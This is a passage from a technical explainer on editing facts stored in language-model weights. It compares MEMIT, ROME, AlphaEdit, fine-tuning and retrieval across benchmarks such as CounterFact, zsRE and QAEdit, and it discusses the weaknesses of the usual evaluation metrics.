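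These totals are a worst case, and they somewhat favor the third rule. For the first two rules, a gap that stays at 1 means that each edit's target output is one unit beyond the current output. If all 100 edits had the same target and the gap were measured again before each edit, the total change would stay below 1 under every rule. The bounds also assume that keys and gaps never exceed a fixed size, which stops being true as a model breaks down.

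The experiments nevertheless showed the same ranking. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 single edits to each of four models. Performance typically degraded after a few hundred edits under rules that ignored earlier edits, but held up for thousands under rules that protected them. With MEMIT's version of the protective rule, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as accuracy at judging the sentiment of movie reviews fell. Other researchers had tried trimming each update after calculating it, which delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

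The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT performed much better. The next table gives its results on Qwen3-8B for CounterFact and for zsRE, a set of real question-and-answer facts. An edit succeeds if the new object is the model's top answer, which is stricter than requiring it to be more likely than the old one. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Measure (%) | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | zsRE, 1,000 edits | zsRE, 10,000 edits |
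|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 98.8 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| Success on rephrasings | 54.4 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| Locality | 11.3 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| MMLU | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

Locality is the share of unrelated prompts for which the original answer still ranks first. Qwen3-8B scored only 8.8%, probably mostly because of how locality is measured. Liu and colleagues give no figure for unedited Qwen3-8B, but they tested SERAC, an editor that leaves the original weights unchanged, on three other models. It scored only 21.6% on Llama 3, 12.5% on GPT-J and 10.2% on GPT-2 XL. After 10,000 edits, the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8%, 11.9% and 9.2% on the same models, so it did little damage there. For Qwen3-8B, the clearest evidence of damage is the decline from 11.3% to 8.8%.

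Ordinary batch editing gave the same success, rephrasing and locality scores on Qwen3-8B. So receiving the edits one by one did not lower the scores in this test, and the weak result on rephrasings comes from the batch method itself.

This agreement depends on how the computer calculates the weights. The table's figures come from recomputing them from the original matrix after every edit. A faster version updates the previous result instead, but its rounding errors build up, and its success rate after 10,000 CounterFact edits was 81.2%. Liu and colleagues' timing is also for the faster version, which took 9 hours to make 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, compared with 16 hours for repeated MEMIT.

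Reproducing the batch solution also gives the wrong result when the same fact changes twice. Least squares weights the outdated target as heavily as the current one, so the output falls between them unless someone first subtracts the old edit from the running totals. MEMIT avoids this problem within a batch by forbidding conflicting requests.

The equivalence is exact only if the edited layers are independent. In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues gave each layer separate targets, but MEMIT's upward pass makes the keys and gaps in each layer depend on the edits below it. When they combined their rule with the upward pass and took all targets from the original model, success on CounterFact was 89.7%, compared with 92.1% for a true batch. When they instead found each new target with the already edited model, success rose to 93.8% on CounterFact and to 98.3% on zsRE, where the batch reached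 91.3%. The batch solution is therefore not the best result available when layers are dependent.

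## Testing what the edited model has learned

Meng and colleagues ran their largest tests on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each contain a false fact to insert and prompts for checking the result. One record changes the position of the football player Percy Snow from linebacker to goaltender. Efficacy is how often the model gives the new object ("goaltender") a higher probability than the old one ("linebacker") on the edit's own prompt. Generalization is the same measure on rephrased prompts, some of which follow an irrelevant sentence. Specificity is how often "linebacker" remains more probable than "goaltender" on prompts about other linebackers, such as Clay Matthews Jr. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low value lowers it sharply.

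Two further scores assess the text the model writes about the subject. Fluency measures how varied the text's short word sequences are, so repetition lowers it. Consistency measures how closely the text's vocabulary matches that of a Wikipedia text about the new object. The table gives the results after 10,000 edits.

| Model and method | Overall | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency | Consistency |
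|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 | 15.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 40.1 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 23.7 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620.4 | 29.3 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 82.0 | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 | 36.9 |

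Efficacy compares the probabilities of only two objects, so a score of 98.9% doesn't mean that GPT-J would answer "goaltender" that often. A third word could be more probable than either. A broken model can also score about 50%, as ROME did, because a random choice between the two objects would produce that result. Fine-tuning had the highest efficacy, but the fine-tuned model's text collapsed into repetition. MEMIT left fluency almost unchanged, and its main drawback was a drop of 9.8 points in specificity.

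Some relations were harder to edit than others. Every method had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays, so changing Michael Jordan's sport is one of the harder cases. For that relation, MEMIT gained generalization but lost specificity.

The zsRE test is stricter, because the new answer has to be the model's first choice. With 10,000 real facts, MEMIT raised efficacy to 96.7% and generalization to 89.7%, both from about 26%. In a smaller trial, Meng and colleagues inserted the constellations of 289 stars, and GPT-J's accuracy on them rose from 53% to 86%. None of these scores cover the reverse of an edited fact. "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", for example, needs a separate edit from "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple".

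### Did other facts survive?

Specificity on zsRE was 27.0% before the edits and 26.6% after them. This small drop doesn't rule out wider damage, because GPT-J gave the expected answer to only about a quarter of the questions before the edits, and the test can't detect damage to the rest.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found the same problem with a newer model. They gave an unedited Llama 3 8B model 2,000 of the zsRE specificity questions, and its answers matched the dataset's on only about 33%. Many editing papers score each token of the answer separately, giving the model the correct earlier tokens. Scored this way, the model got 40.6% on the questions where its answers matched the dataset's and 37.6% on the others. The score therefore hardly depends on whether the model knows the fact. For example, "Institute of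 Technology" is likely to follow "Massachusetts" whatever the question.

CounterFact has the opposite weakness. If an edited model called Clay Matthews a quarterback, it would still pass as long as "linebacker" was more probable than "goaltender". Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with the original model instead of an answer key. One such measure is the KL divergence between their predictions for the token after a question $q$:

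$$D_{KL}\left(f_{\theta}(q)\,\|\,f_{\theta^*}(q)\right)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the original model and $f_{\theta^*}$ the edited one. The value is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. In their experiments, changing how strongly an editor protects old memories, which $\lambda$ controls in MEMIT, affected measures of this kind much more clearly than the usual scores.

### Making the model write its own answer

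Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built a test called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three question-answering datasets. For each model they kept only the questions it had answered wrongly, which left 10,467 for Llama 3 8B. They inserted one correct answer at a time, always starting from the original model. MEMIT succeeded in 96.7% of cases on the usual editing test, but in only 64.9% when the model had to write its own answer. Its scores on older datasets also fell when the model had to write its own answer, from 98.2% to 80.3% on zsRE and from 99.8% to 88.2% on CounterFact.

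The usual test helps the model in two ways. First, it uses teacher forcing, which means the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens before checking each new one. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that starts with the wrong name can still get credit for the rest. Second, the tester ignores anything the model would write beyond the length of the correct answer. Neither kind of help is possible in ordinary use, where nobody has the right answer in advance.

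Yang and colleagues varied each part of the test separately on a sample of 3,000 questions. MEMIT's score fell as the conditions became more realistic.

| Test conditions, each row adding one change | Success |
|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, fixed length, share of matching tokens | 96.5% |
| Task instructions come before the question | 90.7% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 78.6% |
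| Another language model judges the whole answer right or wrong | 70.4% |
| The model decides where to stop | 52.9% |

(The last figure is lower than the 64.9% for the full question set, although the conditions appear to be the same, so the sizes of the steps are only approximate.)

The final step alone accounts for a 17.5-point drop. In these cases the edit produces the right answer but also disrupts the text after it, for example by making the model repeat Röntgen's name over and over. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model began correctly with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

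These were single edits, whereas MEMIT is meant to make thousands. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMIT did better when it made them all in one batch than when it split them up, but its success rate was still below 30%.

### Negation and true-or-false questions

A model that has learned a new fact should not give the new answer where it would be wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* by making small changes to the prompts. One of their edits changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when the prompt ends in "is not". It should also label the statement that her mother tongue is English as true.

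They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, using a version of MEMIT that protects earlier batches. The table shows how often the model gave the new object after normal and negated prompts, and how often it passed the true-or-false test.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B: normal | Negated | True or false | Qwen2.5 7B: normal | Negated | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 64.6% | 93.4% | 72.2% | 37.3% |
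| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 64.4% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 48.8% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 32.8% | 69.9% | 45.6% | 14.9% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 60.9% | 58.0% | 14.8% | 13.6% |

MEMIT's design makes negation difficult. It edits at the last token of the subject's name, and a GPT-style model computes the hidden state there before it gets to "is" or "is not". The edit therefore adds the same vector in both cases, and only later processing can take the "not" into account. MEMIT also doesn't use negated prompts when it searches for that vector. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the edit on "is not English", Llama 3 still gave the new object after 81.5% of the normal CounterFact prompts.

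They conclude that editing relies on shortcuts rather than meaning. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because they give no results for unedited models on the negated prompts. An unedited model might also complete "is not" with "English", and it would be right, since Darrieux's mother tongue is French. So some of the 69.4% may have been there before the edit. An edit at the subject also doesn't always override a negation. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama 3 gave the new object after only 6.2% of negated prompts, against 77.5% of normal ones.

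In the true-or-false test, Liu and colleagues excluded statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, since these can't show that the edit worked. But they kept statements that changed from true to false, so a statement the model already accepted could only lower the score. Qwen2.5's 37.3% is therefore lower than its plain share of "true" answers would be. Llama 3 scored 64.6% on the same dataset, which suggests that the score also depends heavily on the model.

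### Drawing consequences from an edit

An edit specifies the answer to one prompt, but many weight settings would produce that answer and still give different answers to other prompts. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, examined how MEMIT's solution affects those other answers. They used EVOKE, a set of 1,489 false edits of the kind that would make Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft.

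An edit that changes who founded Microsoft should not change the model's answer about when Microsoft was founded. But after MEMIT edited Llama 3.1 8B, the inserted object was more probable than the right answer for 72.9% of questions about the same subject and a different relation, up from 2.2% before editing. For questions about the same relation and a different subject, such as who founded Amazon, the rate rose only from 10.4% to 18.3%. MEMIT had largely tied the new object to the subject, whatever the question. CounterFact's specificity score does not detect this because its prompts are all about other subjects.

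Part of the problem is the step size MEMIT uses when it searches for each target hidden state. It takes large steps, then shortens the added vector if it is too long. Ye and colleagues found that the resulting targets were unlike the model's ordinary hidden states, and that cutting the step size from 0.5 to 0.01 fixed this. With that change alone, MEMIT did better on all their measures than MEMIT-LTI, a variant with added constraints to prevent this kind of overfitting.

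The same edited models did surprisingly well at drawing conclusions from the edited facts in conversation. Ye and colleagues asked them, in ordinary chat messages, questions that combine an edited fact with another fact the model had already learned. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with the new fact. MEMIT raised the average score from 3.4 to 52.0 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.0 to 57.6 in Mistral 7B and from 6.4 to 60.8 in Qwen3.5 9B.

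These models can work through a question in steps. Among the correct answers from a ROME-edited Qwen3.5, 81.3% stated the edited fact first, then used it to reach the conclusion. So the edit doesn't have to change the answer to every related question, as long as the model recalls the new fact while answering. Answers tended to be fully right or fully wrong. With ROME on Qwen3.5, 56.7% got the highest mark and 24.2% got the lowest.

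Reasoning can also undo an edit. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The edits could make the model produce the right next token, but it often returned to the old fact as it reasoned. In other cases it made up a plausible explanation for the new fact.

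### Retrieval

Retrieval can change a model's answers without changing its weights. Ren and colleagues compared weight editors, including MEMIT, with SCR, a simple retrieval method. SCR stores new facts as text, finds those relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. It outperformed all the weight editors in their tests. The table compares SCR and AlphaEdit on zsRE. AlphaEdit was the best weight editor in the sequential test on the DeepSeek model.

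| Measure (%) | Unedited | AlphaEdit | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited questions | 3.0 | 46.0 | 90.0 |
| Rephrasings | 3.0 | 35.0 | 90.0 |
| Unrelated questions | 15.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Consequences of the edits | 4.4 | 7.6 | 45.3 |

Retrieval has an easier task, since the model only needs to use a fact already in its prompt. This is an advantage for someone who just wants correct answers. SCR also leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't damage the knowledge stored in them, and adding a fact takes little time. But searching for facts and processing longer prompts slows down answers, while a model with edited weights answers as fast as before. The case for weight editing is therefore stronger when a model answers a large number of questions and its facts seldom change.

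Ren and colleagues also offer an explanation of why weight edits do wider damage. Hidden states vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. For each direction $k$, they divide the change caused by an edit, $c_k$, by the typical size of the hidden states in that direction:

$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the singular value for the direction, which measures the total variation along it over $n$ samples. If hidden states normally vary by 0.01 in some direction, a change of 0.1 is ten times the usual size. But the same change would hardly matter in a direction that varies by 5.

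As MEMIT edits accumulated, a higher typical $R_k$ was associated with lower success (rank correlation −0.96). This is weak evidence of causation, because both quantities change as the number of edits grows. For AlphaEdit there was no clear relationship. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis, and they don't rule out that better weight editors could work.

### Fine-tuning in mini-batches

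Fine-tuning looked like a poor alternative to MEMIT in the original tests. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), from the group behind QAEdit, argue that editing researchers have often used it badly. Many implementations train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move to the next and never return. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way on five groups of 200 facts, success on the first group had fallen to 51% by the end, compared with 96% on the last. When they instead went through the whole list several times in small mixed batches, as ordinary fine-tuning does, success was at least 97% on all five groups.

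They also tried 160 places to train in Llama 3, covering five choices of component in each of its 32 layers. The edits succeeded in almost any place, but the choice of place affected results on rephrased prompts and general ability. They chose the second MLP matrix in layer 22. MEMIT edits the same kind of matrix, but in much earlier layers. The next table compares the resulting method, LocFT-BF, with MEMIT and AlphaEdit after 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. The models had to write their own answers. General ability is the average score on five tests, and the unedited model averaged 57.3%.

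| Dataset and method | Success | Rephrasings | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| zsRE, AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| zsRE, LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% |
| CounterFact, MEMIT | 71.9% | 48.5% | 19.3% |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 94.3% | 39.9% | 54.1% |
| CounterFact, LocFT-BF | 99.7% | 33.2% | 57.1% |

LocFT-BF was also faster, taking 0.27 seconds per zsRE edit compared with 9.9 for MEMIT. In the largest test, Yang and colleagues made 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5 72B. The edited model answered 99.8% of the edited questions and 57.6% of the rephrasings correctly, and its general ability score fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

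The comparison puts MEMIT at a disadvantage because it uses sequential editing, and MEMIT is known to break down when applied repeatedly. LocFT-BF can return to every fact in the list. If new facts arrive, it has to train again on the accumulated list, though Yang and colleagues consider the compute required low enough to be practical.

On CounterFact, LocFT-BF did worse than MEMIT on rephrasings. Many of those prompts begin with irrelevant text, and MEMIT accounts for this by placing random text before the prompt when it searches for each target. When Yang and colleagues gave LocFT-BF the same kind of varied examples, it overtook both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Their main comparison doesn't include tests of facts about similar subjects, negated prompts, or questions about consequences, so it is unclear whether LocFT-BF avoids the faults MEMIT showed on these stricter tests.
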